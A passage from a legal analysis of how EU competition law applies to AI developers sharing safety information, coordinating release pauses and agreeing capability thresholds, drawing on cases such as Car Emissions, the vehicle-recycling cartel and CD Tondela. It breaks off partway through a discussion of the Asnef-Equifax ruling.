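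The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a note to the OECD, describes commercially sensitive information as an open-ended category and says that no level of detail can be ruled out in the abstract as too low. A remark that one developer's next model is "slipping a bit" could be commercially sensitive if a competitor can work out the rest.

### What developers can usually discuss

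The European Commission also lists information that is generally not sensitive, including the general state of an industry, public policy and regulation, general non-proprietary technology, and non-confidential technical issues "such as standards or health and safety matters". The list also includes non-strategic scientific data that benefits consumers.

AI developers can therefore discuss many safety topics. For example, A, B, C and D can discuss how to design a test for deceptive behaviour, why a known type of attack works, or what a draft law would require, without revealing anything about their own products. The Commission does not say whether "health and safety" covers a criminal's misuse of a product, but its list is not exhaustive, so a discussion of misuse could qualify anyway.

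The exception covers technical issues that are non-confidential and relevant to the industry in general. A dangerous flaw in A's unreleased model is a safety matter, but the exception does not cover it because it is confidential and concerns one company. The Commission similarly allows competitors to discuss whether equipment suits a task, but not whether one of them plans to adopt it. A and B can therefore discuss whether a type of monitor works, but A should not tell B that its next model will include one.

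One of the Commission's examples resembles AI developers lobbying together. Competitors worried about stricter environmental rules meet to agree on a common position, and exchange information about the environmental characteristics of their existing products. This is lawful as long as the information is historical and does not reveal their intended strategies. It becomes risky when they discuss products in development or how they would react to each other. By the same reasoning, A and B could compare past safety results of their released models while preparing a joint response to a draft AI law, but they should not discuss whether their next models would comply.

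### Four features that change sensitivity

Information is usually less sensitive if nobody can tell which company it came from. Aggregating figures achieves this only if the participants cannot work out the individual figures. If developers A and B each report how often jailbreaks succeed against their unreleased models and receive the average, each can calculate the other's rate. For example, if A's rate is 2% and the average is 3%, B's rate must be 4%. If C and D also take part, A can calculate only the average for the other three.

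Even well-aggregated data can be risky in a stable market with very few firms. An unexpectedly low average price would show that someone had cut prices, and the others could retaliate without knowing who it was. The OECD cites economic research in which firms sustained near-perfect collusion with aggregated sales data, because they could infer each other's conduct from it. The market for AI models is concentrated, but its rapid change makes this kind of collusion harder.

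The European Commission says that raw data may be less sensitive than data processed into meaningful information, particularly if each recipient has its own way of processing it. This may be true of unsorted attack logs, but raw model outputs are often likely to be more sensitive than processed results. A competitor with 10,000 answers from a developer's unreleased model could measure almost any of the model's abilities, while a single score for resisting jailbreaks would reveal much less.

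Whether information is commercially sensitive depends partly on its age. Information becomes historical when it is no longer useful for predicting what a company will do. The Commission suggests that this may happen once its age is several times the length of the industry's average pricing cycle, or of the average contract if contract length shows how often prices are renegotiated. The age of the data that companies normally use for decisions also matters. In past cases the Commission treated company-specific data more than a year old as historical, but this is not a fixed rule. In a 2019 case involving Sony, the EU's General Court found that past auction results were still highly relevant to competitors.

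No official test determines when an AI evaluation becomes historical. If A replaces its main model every four months, an evaluation from a year ago is three models old and probably historical. A six-month-old evaluation is harder to classify. It may be obsolete if A has since redesigned the model, but it is still informative if the next model will use the same safeguards. Before sharing an evaluation, a cautious developer would wait until it had released a successor, then check whether the old result still helped predict its next product. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023) criticised the Guidelines for leaving substantial uncertainty about current and recent information.

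A series of old results can also reveal more than any single result. In *Banco BPN*, the Court noted that the banks could deduce each other's intentions by combining production volumes with other information, according to Lawyers Week's *CJEU Case C-298/22 Banco BPN/BIC Português and Others*.

Information is usually not sensitive if a company has published it for a legitimate reason and all competitors and customers can easily get it. It does not count as public if it is so expensive to collect that others do not try. Information that companies share shortly before publication may still be confidential, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Lenders Beware*. For example, if developer A sends developer B the results for a new model a week before publishing them, B could use that week to change its prices or its own launch.

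An exchange can also add to what is already public, for example through more detail, more frequent updates or comments on what a rival should do. Norwegian supermarket groups argued that the prices they shared were publicly observable. The OECD reports that Norway's competition authority found that exchanging them several times a day weakened the incentive to cut prices, because rivals could match any cut within hours. The OECD also warns that language models are likely to make it easier to extract useful intelligence from public documents. This weakens the assumption that public information is harmless, though it does not make publishing safety reports unlawful.

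Recent and detailed data are not always strategic. Spain's competition authority lost a case in which cigarette manufacturers had received each other's daily sales data through a wholesaler. The reviewing court considered the data mainly logistical and found that the authority had not shown how the market would have developed without the exchange.

### Sorting the information

The classifications below apply to exchanges between competing developers. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, risks and safety tests.

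| Information | Commercially sensitive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published system cards | Usually not | Customers and all competitors can read them |
| Results on released models | Usually not | Others can often run similar tests; results that need special access may reveal more |
| Results on unreleased models | Usually | They may show how good the next product will be or whether it will be late |
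| Capability forecasts | Depends on whose models they cover | Forecasts for the whole industry are general; a developer's forecast for its own models may reveal its plans |
| Training compute and schedules | Usually | They reveal capacity, costs and when a new model may be ready |
| Release dates | Yes, until the developer announces them | Competitors could time their own launches and prices around them |
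| Jailbreak methods | Usually not | Many work against several developers' models; a method that reveals how an unreleased model works is different |
| Safeguard designs | Depends on the detail | General principles are technical knowledge; secret designs and plans to use them can affect competition |
| Incident reports | Depends on the contents | The cause and the fix are usually technical; customer names and planned delays are commercial |

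Commercial sensitivity is different from danger to the public. A jailbreak that extracts weapons instructions from every leading model may be too dangerous to publish, but it reveals little about any developer's strategy. A release date is highly useful to a competitor, even though disclosing it does the public no harm.

A developer can also give a regulator information that it should keep from its rivals. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission sent requests to more than 30 AI companies after several hacking incidents involving AI models. Answering such a request does not by itself share anything with competitors. If a law requires developers to inform each other directly, Article 101(1) still applies to anything they choose to share beyond what that law requires.

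### Scores, forecasts and thresholds

Tests for dangerous capabilities often measure skills that customers pay for. A model that is good at finding and exploiting flaws in software is probably also good at repairing them. If developer A shares a high score on a hacking test with developer B, B may infer that A's next model will be a strong coding product. B could then bring forward its launch, or delay a planned price cut until A's model appears. In its 2021 *Car Emissions* decision, the Commission objected to competitors exchanging information about future product characteristics that matter to consumers.

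This is less of a problem for a released model, because customers can already try its coding abilities. For an unreleased one, A could share the percentage by which its safeguards reduce successful attacks without revealing how capable the model is. A fall from 50% to 10% is an 80% reduction, but so is a fall from 10% to 2%, so B cannot work out A's original score from the percentage alone. B would learn something about the quality of A's safeguards, which may itself matter to customers, but much less about the model's general strength.

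Forecasts can reveal launch dates without mentioning them. A prediction that the industry's best models will be able to run a complete cyberattack by the end of next year is general if it relies on public evidence. But if developer A tells developer B that its own next model will probably have that ability in March, and B knows that A usually tests models for two months before release, B can expect a launch in May. Sharing such a forecast is risky even though it may turn out to be wrong.

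Even a technical detail such as a safety threshold can help competitors predict a developer's release plans. Suppose developer A has publicly promised not to release any model that scores above 60% on a hacking test until it has built stronger safeguards. A has published the scores of its last three models, which were 30%, 42% and 54%. Because the scores have risen by 12 percentage points each time, competitor B can predict that the next model will score about 66% and that A will have to delay it.

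B may act on this prediction, because competition law lets companies adapt intelligently to what they expect their rivals to do. The position changes if A privately tells B that the new model scored 66%. B no longer has to guess, and it knows it can launch later or keep its prices high without facing A's new model. Telling B only that the model "failed" would reveal just as much, because the threshold is public.

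A and B would face a similar problem if they told each other which thresholds they planned to adopt. Each could then estimate which of the other's products would be late, even before either had test results. If they want outside advice on where to set a threshold, each can consult E separately, provided E does not pass on what it learns.

### One-way disclosure

Competitors can break the law even if information passes in only one direction. If A reveals its plans to B, even at a single meeting, and B asked for the information or accepts it, this can be a concerted practice. Authorities may presume that B takes account of the information if it remains active on the market, so they do not have to prove that the disclosure influenced B's conduct.

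According to the European Union, B can rebut the presumption only by making clear to the other participants that it does not want the information or by reporting the exchange to the authorities. Keeping quiet is not enough, so a private note saying that B ignored what it heard would be weak protection.

The European Commission describes how a company can distance itself in a meeting. If A mentions a launch date during a discussion of test methods, B's representative should immediately say that B cannot discuss the subject and ask to move on. If A continues, the representative should leave in a way that makes the reason obvious to everyone. The shared minutes should record the objection and the departure. If there are no minutes, B should record them in its own notes. The other participants must understand that B is distancing itself, so quietly leaving to take a phone call is not enough.

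An email from A to the personal addresses of B's employees does not by itself prove that they knew what it said. Other evidence may support a presumption that they did, but B must have a chance to rebut it, for example by showing that nobody opened the message until some time later. B would find this much harder to show if the message was in a chat channel that both companies' researchers use every day. If A posts its training schedule there, B should reply that it does not want such information. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *When Talking Things Through Is the Problem, Not the Solution* (2024), recommends that companies always distance themselves when in doubt.

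B can reject the training schedule and stay in the safety project to keep discussing jailbreaks, as long as A stops sharing its plans.

### When public statements become signals

Most public information about products helps customers. When a petrol station displays its current prices, rivals can see them, but drivers can also use them to compare stations. Customers can use AI developers' published prices, release announcements and safety results for current models in much the same way.

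Statements about intentions are riskier, especially if the company has not committed to them. In one of the European Commission's examples, four suppliers with 70% of a market announce prices months in advance and often revise them before they take effect, while their executives comment publicly on how competitors should change prices. The suppliers can use these announcements to coordinate, even though customers cannot rely on them. AI developers could create a similar problem if they repeatedly announced and changed launch dates while saying in the press which of them should delay.

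Companies can discuss a shared problem in public, but the Commission advises them not to explain how they would respond to it. Read literally, this advice would stop a developer from saying what it plans to do about a new type of attack. The developer has a strong reason to tell customers about a fix it has decided to introduce, because customers can use the information to protect themselves. It would be harder for the developer to justify speculating in public about whether it might delay its next three models.

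The Commission looks for signals to competitors in companies' public statements. In January 2024 it inspected Michelin and other tyre manufacturers because it suspected them of using earnings calls, in which executives answer investors' questions, to influence each other's prices. Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* reports that the Commission had first searched hundreds of thousands of call transcripts for about 500 two-word terms, some about strategic decisions and others about competitors' behaviour. Officials then read the tyre companies' transcripts and noted phrases such as "we want to send a signal".

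Michelin argued that such remarks were normal and that it had only answered analysts' questions. In July 2025 the General Court accepted that the Commission could still suspect signalling, but annulled the inspection decision for an earlier period because the evidence was too weak. The court ruled only on whether the Commission had enough grounds to inspect, not on whether Michelin had broken the law. Michelin said it would continue to defend itself, according to the European Rubber Journal's *Michelin welcomes EU court ruling in antitrust case*.

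### "We would slow down if our rivals did"

If A's chief executive said this in an interview about AI safety, the closest example in the Guidelines would be the chief executive who tells investors that her industry needs higher prices and that she would follow any increase her competitors announced. The European Commission thinks her statement could be a unilateral invitation to collude. If competitors respond with similar statements, or behave in a way that shows they took the invitation into account, there may be a concerted practice.

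The statement about slowing down has the same basic structure, because A's conduct would depend on what its rivals did. The Commission advises companies to avoid public announcements of this kind. The motive is different, but customers would still get new models later if the companies acted on the statement. Customers also gain little from the statement, because A has not told them whether or when it will slow down.

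A's case differs from the Commission's example in ways that help A. The producer in the example sells a homogeneous product and refers to successful price increases ten years earlier. AI models differ more and improve quickly, so companies would find it harder to agree on what slowing down means and to check that everyone is doing it. A's chief executive also gave no date or amount and may have been contributing to a real public debate. The sentence alone is unlikely to prove an infringement, but small changes would affect the risk.

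| Statement by A's chief executive | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Governments should require every developer to slow down." | Low | Proposes a public policy |
| "We are postponing our next model until it passes our tests." | Low | Announces A's own decision, which customers can use |
| "We may slow down next year." | Moderate | Reveals an intention but gives customers nothing definite |
| "We would slow down if our rivals did." | High | Tells rivals how A would respond to them |
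| "If B waits three months, so will we. If B launches, we will too." | Very high | Offers B a reward for waiting and a penalty for launching |

Suppose B's chief executive says a week later that B would slow down too, and both companies then postpone their models. An authority would then have two public statements and matching conduct, together much stronger evidence than A's interview alone. It would still have to consider other explanations, such as a shortage of computing power at both companies.

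The Commission says that B may reduce its risk by publicly distancing itself from A's statement or reporting it. The law firm Luther, in *No carte blanche for dawn raids under EU antitrust law*, calls this advice highly controversial. The advice is open to objection because B did not attend a meeting or ask for the information, and developers would have to monitor and answer each other's interviews. B could say that it sets its release schedule independently. It should also keep dated records of the test results and business reasons behind any delay. These records would be most useful if B had made its decision before A's interview.

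## When cooperation restricts competition by object

If an authority decides that A and B coordinated their delays, it must then decide whether the coordination restricts competition by object. If it does, the authority need not prove any harm to competition, and the companies lose several defences, including the protection for small market shares. Agreements to delay models, limit safety testing or keep quiet about safety can all restrict competition by object, even if the developers mean well.

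### The test

To decide whether an agreement restricts competition by object, an authority examines its content, its objectives, and its legal and economic context, including the nature of the product and how the market actually works. The Court of Justice of the European Union recently set out the full test in *CD Tondela and Others* (2026), a judgment about Portuguese football clubs. It repeated that the category of restrictions by object must be interpreted strictly, and that an authority must give precise reasons for placing an agreement in it.

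If competitors fix prices, limit production capacity or divide up customers, the authority needs only a brief look at the context to find a restriction by object. Other agreements count as restrictions by object only if they have a "manifest anticompetitive rationale", and the authority must examine their context more thoroughly.

To find that an agreement restricts competition by object, an authority can rely on past experience with similar agreements or on the specific characteristics of a new one. The European Commission says it can class an agreement as a restriction by object even if it has never done so with a similar agreement. The lack of decisions about safety cooperation therefore gives AI developers little assurance that their own agreements will not be classed this way.

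The Court of Justice of the European Union looks at an agreement's objective aims regarding competition. An agreement can therefore restrict competition by object even if the companies had no wish to restrict competition or were pursuing a legitimate goal. An authority may still use evidence of bad intentions against them.

### Exchanges of information

An exchange of commercially sensitive information is a restriction by object if it can remove uncertainty about the timing, extent and details of changes in competitors' conduct. The European Union considers this uncertainty part of how a market normally works, because each company has to make its own decisions without knowing exactly what its rivals will do.

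The European Commission lists information whose exchange has been a restriction by object in individual cases:

- current prices and future pricing intentions;
- current and future production capacities;
- current or future commercial strategy;
- forecasts of current and future demand;
- forecasts of future sales;
- future product characteristics that are relevant to consumers.

The last item matters most for safety work. If A tells B how well its next model will resist jailbreaks, it may reveal a characteristic that business customers care about. Whether such an exchange is unlawful also depends on its context and objectives.

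Four judgments of the Court of Justice show how this test developed. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), mobile phone operators met once and discussed cutting the payments they made to dealers who sold subscriptions. The Court held that a single meeting can be enough, and that the information exchanged need not concern consumer prices.

In *Dole* (2015), banana importers discussed factors that influenced their weekly quotation prices before setting them. The Court upheld the finding of a restriction by object, even though the quotation prices were not the prices customers finally paid. AI developers who avoid mentioning launch dates could face the same finding if they discuss how many weeks of testing their next models still need.

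*HSBC* (2023) concerned an exchange of information between banks that traded derivatives linked to euro interest rates. HSBC argued that part of the exchange was good for competition. The Court rejected the argument, and the Commission now cites the judgment for the standard of proof that such arguments must meet.

The last of the four is *Banco BPN* (2024), which concerned Portuguese banks. Guyon and Klein (2024), in *The ECJ is Not Banking on Credit Institutions (Banco BPN Case)*, describe it as the Court's first ruling that a standalone exchange of information between credit institutions can restrict competition by object. Some of the information concerned the banks' intentions to change their credit spreads, the margins they add to a reference interest rate. According to a summary of the judgment published by IEU Monitoring, if the Portuguese court confirmed this, the exchange could only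 have been intended to distort competition. The Court left the final finding to the Portuguese court.

### When benefits raise a reasonable doubt

Companies can argue that their cooperation helps competition. The European Commission accepts this argument only if the benefits are proven, relevant, specific to the cooperation and significant enough to raise a reasonable doubt about whether the cooperation is harmful enough to restrict competition by object. If it accepts the argument, the Commission must then fully analyse the cooperation's effects and may still find a restriction.

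Suppose A and B discover the same flaw in their current models and tell each other when they will fix it. If one company released its fix first, attackers could study it and use the flaw against the other company's customers. Records of earlier attacks could prove that coordinating the fixes protects customers. The same records would not justify sharing the launch dates of their next models, because those dates have nothing to do with the flaw.

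*CD Tondela* shows which benefits count when deciding whether an agreement restricts competition by object. In March 2020 the Portuguese football league suspended its season because of COVID-19, with ten rounds left. In April the clubs agreed not to hire any player who ended his contract because of difficulties caused by the pandemic. Portugal's competition authority found a restriction by object, and the clubs appealed.

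The Court of Justice held that an agreement between clubs not to hire each other's players is a restriction by object unless a specific examination of its content, aims and context shows otherwise. An emergency does not by itself justify an exception to Article 101(1), but the national court had to take the circumstances into account. Without the agreement, rich clubs could have hired their opponents' players before the season resumed. The agreement restricted competition for players, but the national court could find that it also protected competition on the pitch.

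The Court distinguished this from an agreement that pursues a legitimate aim unrelated to competition. AI developers would have to address this distinction, because preventing a catastrophe is plainly a legitimate aim but not obviously a pro-competitive one.

### The Car Emissions decision

The Commission's most relevant precedent for AI safety is its July 2021 decision against Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche. The companies' engineers met regularly to discuss a system that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more AdBlue, so the driver must refill the tank more often or the car needs a bigger tank.

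The carmakers agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. They also reached a common understanding of average AdBlue consumption and exchanged sensitive information on these points. According to the Commission's press release, reprinted in EACCNY's *Antitrust*, they had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but avoided competing to do so from June 2009 to October 2014.

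The Commission classed this as a restriction by object because it limited technical development, which Article 101(1)(b) expressly mentions. It did not decide whether the cars met the legal emission limits, so complying with those limits would not have been a defence. It also found no sign that the companies had coordinated on illegal devices for cheating emissions tests. It dropped a related allegation about particle filters for petrol cars because the evidence was too weak.

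The fines came to about €875 million, with €502 million for Volkswagen and €373 million for BMW. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* points out, however, that leniency gives little protection against later claims for damages. All the companies admitted taking part.

The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because this was its first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development. AI developers should not expect the same discount, because this decision now gives them guidance.

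The Commission's competition department also told the carmakers which parts of their technical cooperation it saw no reason to pursue. Its letter, the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), gives reasons for each of eight activities, though it is not a formal decision. The last column of the table below suggests a similar activity for AI developers.

| What the carmakers did | Why the department did not object | Similar AI activity |
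|---|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for AdBlue dosing together | Each company set it up with its own data for each car model | Build a shared monitoring tool that each developer configures itself |
| Focused joint development on liquid systems | Each remained free to develop and sell other technologies | Choose one interpretability method for a joint project |
| Standardised the AdBlue filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump | Agree on a common interface for outside evaluators |
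| Wrote specifications for parts | They set minimum quality requirements that each company could exceed | Write minimum requirements for evaluation software |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Suppliers could make one product for all the cars | Agree on quality standards for test data |
| Discussed warnings to refill the tank | Customers did not appear to choose cars on this basis | Agree on the wording of basic safety warnings |
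| Discussed a network for supplying AdBlue | They needed one, and could share demand data if it was anonymous and aggregated | Plan shared facilities for secure testing |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | They sought only to influence legislation | Respond jointly to a draft AI law |

The department noted that, for most of the technical items, the cooperation did not appear to make the emissions system less effective. It also considered it important that each company was free to do more. A shared monitoring tool would therefore become much riskier legally if A and B also agreed not to use a better one.

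### An agreement on what not to advertise

In April 2025 the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their European trade association, ACEA, about €458 million for a cartel over the recycling of end-of-life vehicles. The cartel lasted from 2002 to 2017, and Mercedes-Benz avoided a fine by revealing it. Delano, a Luxembourg news outlet, reports that Volkswagen received the largest fine, €127.7 million.

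The carmakers had agreed not to pay the companies that dismantled the cars. They also agreed not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled, recovered and reused, or how much recycled material new cars contained. According to the Commission's press release in Auto Recycling World's *Commission fines car manufacturers and association €458 million*, they wanted to keep buyers from considering this information, which could reduce the pressure on carmakers to do more than the law required.

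The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) announced a parallel decision the same day. According to the CMA's *Car industry settles competition law case*, the carmakers agreed not to advertise that a car exceeded the legal minimum of 85% recyclability, even when it did. They set out the agreement in a document called the "ELV Charta", which was meant to "avoid a competitive race". Some carmakers complained when others broke the agreement. The CMA found a restriction by object under UK law and made no finding about the effects on customers.

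The penalties differed by participants' roles. Renault had asked to be exempt from the agreement not to advertise recycled material, and the Commission reduced its fine but still held it liable. The Commission fined ACEA €500,000 for organising meetings and contacts, and the CMA found that ACEA had also intervened when carmakers broke the terms. An AI industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum would run a similar risk if it policed an agreement between its members about what they may say.

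### Testing, release dates and safety claims

Suppose the law requires a two-week test for cyberattack risks. A and B could each run a six-week test that finds more flaws, but they agree to run only the two-week test. This closely resembles *Car Emissions*. The European Commission also says that an understanding not to sell products more environmentally friendly than the law requires is a restriction by object, and an agreement to limit safety testing to the legal minimum should be treated the same way.

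The agreement could restrict competition even if, as A and B might argue, customers never see the tests in the way that drivers notice how often they have to refill a tank. Banks and other business customers may choose a model partly on its safety results, and the agreement would also limit technical development.

A and B would run much less legal risk if they agreed on a four-week minimum and left each other free to test for longer. Such a minimum does not stop anyone from competing to be safer, but it can still raise costs or shut out smaller rivals, so it needs its own assessment.

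Agreeing on release dates is even more likely to be a restriction by object. If A and B decide to launch in the same month, or take turns, customers lose the benefit of their competition to release better models. Merely exchanging planned dates can also be a restriction by object, and so can exchanging a range of dates narrow enough to plan around.

AI developers might agree not to advertise their scores on safety tests because they worry that companies will train models to do well on the tests without making the models safer. Their motive would be better than the carmakers', but they would still be hiding differences that help customers choose and that reward the safest developer. The developers could instead design a better test together and let each company decide whether to publish its score. Each company could also decide on its own to stop advertising scores it considers misleading.

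Developers that lend staff to a joint project may also want to promise not to hire each other's researchers. Such a promise is risky after *CD Tondela*. In 2025 the Commission also treated a no-hire promise between the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo as a restriction by object, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*. The two companies had also exchanged sensitive information and divided up markets. A and B might be able to justify a narrow promise that covers the joint team while the project lasts, but not one that covers all their safety staff.

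### Agreed pauses and capability ceilings

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose a system in which AI developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers learn of the failure and also pause related work. The developers then study the danger, introduce safeguards, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

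They describe four versions of the system, each with a different position under Article 101:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure. A decision that a developer really makes alone is lawful, but privately telling rivals about a failed test can lead to a concerted practice.
- Developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. This is plainly an agreement between competitors.
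- Developers hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails its tests. This is also an agreement. The auditor could be liable too if it knowingly helps them coordinate, because the prohibition covers more than the companies that sell in the affected market.
- The law requires developers to test and pause. Article 101 then does not apply, provided that they have no room left to compete.

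Alaga and Schuett themselves identify antitrust law as an obstacle, as Felstead later did for US law. A related idea is a capability ceiling, an agreement among developers not to build models above a certain level of ability or computing power. It may have no end date, so it can restrict competition for much longer than a pause.

Suppose A, B and C, which together have 70% of the market, agree that if any of their models scores above 60% on a hacking test, all three will stop training larger models for three months. There is a strong argument that this is a restriction by object. Article 101(1)(b) prohibits agreements that limit production or technical development, and this one does so directly. Customers would wait longer for better models, and none of the three would have to fear another getting ahead during the pause.

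The Court's 2008 judgment in *Beef Industry Development Society* supports this argument. Irish beef processors had agreed to reduce their industry's large excess capacity. The Court held that the agreement restricted competition by object even though the companies wanted to deal with a crisis. *CD Tondela* confirms that neither an emergency nor a legitimate goal is enough by itself to avoid that finding.

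The developers' best reply starts from the rule that the by-object category is read strictly. No authority has experience with pauses meant to prevent catastrophic harm, and this one would be temporary and depend on evidence of danger. A, B and C would keep selling their current models and competing on price. The companies in *Car Emissions* and the recycling case avoided doing better for the environment, whereas these developers would be trying to make their products safer. On this argument, a court should examine the pause's effects before condemning it.

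Most of these differences concern the motive for the pause or how much competition would remain, but to benefit from *CD Tondela*, the developers would need to show that the pause helps competition. They might argue that customers cannot tell safe models from dangerous ones, so a careful developer loses sales to a careless one. A pause to develop a reliable test would then let them compete on safety. An authority could answer that the developers can create the test without stopping all work on larger models.

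The comparison with football is also weak because a club cannot produce a competition without opponents able to field a proper team, while an AI developer can sell a model without its rivals. The clubs' agreement protected the competition they offered to fans, but a pause would suspend part of the competition between AI developers.

A broad pause by the leading developers would therefore probably be a restriction by object. A narrower agreement would be easier to defend. For example, each developer could promise not to release a model that can give detailed instructions for making a biological weapon until its safeguards reliably block those instructions. Each would design its own safeguards, continue its research and launch as soon as it was ready. Hardly any lawful customer wants such instructions, so the agreement would restrict little legitimate competition. A similar limit on hacking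 skill would be harder to defend, because customers use the same skill to find and repair flaws.

The classification matters because developers cannot rely on the public interest under Article 101(1) to defend a restriction by object. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepts that some other agreements escape the prohibition if they pursue a legitimate public objective, use means necessary to achieve it, and restrict competition no more than they need to. This rule comes from cases about Dutch lawyers and anti-doping rules in sport.

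This route would suit safety agreements better than Article 101(3), which focuses on the parties' customers, because it could take everyone else's safety into account directly. But the Court developed the rule mainly for bodies that regulate a profession or sport, and in *CD Tondela* it distinguished such bodies' rules from an agreement among the clubs themselves. A private agreement between A, B and C might therefore not qualify, even if it restricted competition only by effect.

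## Designing an exchange of incident and threat data

An exchange of information that does not restrict competition by object can still be unlawful because of its effects on competition. When AI developers share reports of attacks and failures, those effects depend on what the reports contain, who reads them and whether other developers can join the exchange.

### What developers already share

All the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed its information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

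- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways to poison training data;
- threats, such as the methods and possible identity of people trying to break into a model or manipulate it;
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

In the first year, members shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve a harmless or harmful purpose.

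The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine safety and security purposes for which the six members may use the information they receive, including improving safeguards, doing safety research and planning how to respond to incidents.

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement does not cover prices, training schedules or release dates. So far members have shared information only with each other, though the Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers. The Forum says its arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure antitrust compliance, but it has not publicly described them in detail, so outsiders cannot tell which employees see the information or whether anyone removes the sender's name. Information about "capabilities of concern" needs the most care when the model is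 unreleased.

Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the Forum to detect distillation, the copying of a model's abilities from its outputs. They have not said publicly which data they exchange for this purpose.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, shows most clearly why developers would pool such data. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on a large scale. They say the Chinese companies spread their requests across several providers and switch routes automatically when one is blocked, so each developer may see only part of a campaign. But the accused companies also compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the three would run a much greater legal risk by agreeing whom to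 cut off than by only exchanging signs of suspicious use.

In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what security information antitrust law lets them share. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would go further, though it would not change Article 101. According to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, the bill would create a narrow antitrust exception for information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data.

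### Judging an exchange by its effects

An exchange is likely to harm competition only if the participants cover a large enough share of the market. With a smaller share, participants who colluded could lose customers to competitors outside the exchange. The European Commission gives no figure, because the necessary share depends on the market and the type of exchange. A to D together have 74% of the market, which would probably be enough. The Commission also accepts that some exchanges bring benefits only if they cover much of the market. For example, a warning system that reached one developer in five would leave attackers many other models to try.

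Concentration matters because a few companies can reach an understanding more easily than many, and can more easily notice when one breaks it. Collusion is also easier if the companies have similar costs and products, demand is stable and new competitors find it hard to enter. A and B alone have 60% of the market, and new competitors find it hard to enter because training a leading model is expensive. Both facts make collusion among A to D easier, but their products differ and change quickly, which makes it harder.

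The European Commission also considers how much an exchange adds to what competitors already know. A list of jailbreaks that users have posted online adds little, while a monthly table of each developer's computing power would add a great deal.

The more often companies exchange sensitive data, the more easily they can monitor each other. Occasional exchanges may be enough for collusion in a market with long contracts, while companies in a fast-changing market usually need more frequent ones. A yearly summary of AI incidents would therefore do little to help developers collude, but a live feed of each developer's test results could help them a great deal.

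Aggregating data does not remove the risk of collusion in a tight oligopoly, a market dominated by a few firms. In one of the Commission's examples, three companies with 80% of a stable market exchange cost data to compare their efficiency. The Commission thinks even aggregated data could help them collude.

Suppose developers A to D have come to expect, without any written agreement, that none of them will train a larger model this year. Their exchange reports the total number of incidents in models under test, normally about five a month. One month the total jumps to 20. Nobody can see who reported the extra incidents, but everyone suspects that one developer is testing a large new model, and the others may start training their own. Each developer can foresee this response, so it has less to gain from training a larger model first. The statistics should therefore cover only released models.

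### Counterfeit goods and medicine shortages

The Guidelines contain no example about AI incidents, but two of their examples are similar. In the first, a brand owner finds counterfeit products for sale on social media. Her lawyers ask one platform to block the seller and the platforms to share details such as the seller's name and IP address, so that the seller cannot move to another platform. The European Commission finds no restriction by object and thinks the details are unlikely to be commercially sensitive. It advises the platforms to document their exchanges and suggests confidentiality agreements. If they need to share sensitive information, they should limit it to what they need to identify the seller.

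A report about someone who tries the same jailbreak on several AI models is very similar to a report in the counterfeiting exchange, because it describes an outsider's wrongdoing and reveals little about any developer's plans. However, the Commission saw no disadvantage for companies left out of the counterfeiting exchange because the counterfeit sales did not affect them, whereas a developer that misses a jailbreak warning remains exposed to the attack.

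Distillation is less like counterfeiting, because the suspected wrongdoer may be a competitor and the developers gain commercially from stopping the distillation. They would need to show that the data they share identify violations of their terms and do not simply help them keep a cheaper rival out of the market.

The second example concerns producers of essential medical products that often run short. Their industry association wants to collect data on demand, stocks and production capacity and share the results with its members. These data are commercially sensitive, but the purpose is good for competition, so the Commission in principle looks at the exchange's effects. It suggests that a consultancy collect the data and return only aggregated results. If the producers must exchange more, for instance to decide where to increase production, they should share only what is indispensable,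 avoid discussing prices and stop once the shortage is no longer urgent. Any manufacturer of the product should be able to take part, whether or not it belongs to the association.

Reports of AI agents misbehaving in tests are closer to this second example, because they come from inside the developer and may reveal what it is building. An intermediary can protect that information as the consultancy does. Aggregation is less useful here than for a producer planning from a total, because engineers need the details of a specific flaw to repair it. Attacks on AI models will also probably outlast any shortage, so an AI exchange needs to expire on a fixed date unless its members can justify renewing it.

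### The danger to outsiders

The Court of Justice considered a shared database in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Asnef-Equifax v Ausbanc* (2006). Spanish lenders planned a register of borrowers' debts and missed payments, and a consumer association challenged it. The Court held that such a register does not by its nature restrict competition, because it helps lenders judge the risk of lending. It also has no restrictive effect, in principle, if it meets three conditions:

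1. The market is not highly concentrated.
2. Nobody can identify the lenders from the register, directly or indirectly.
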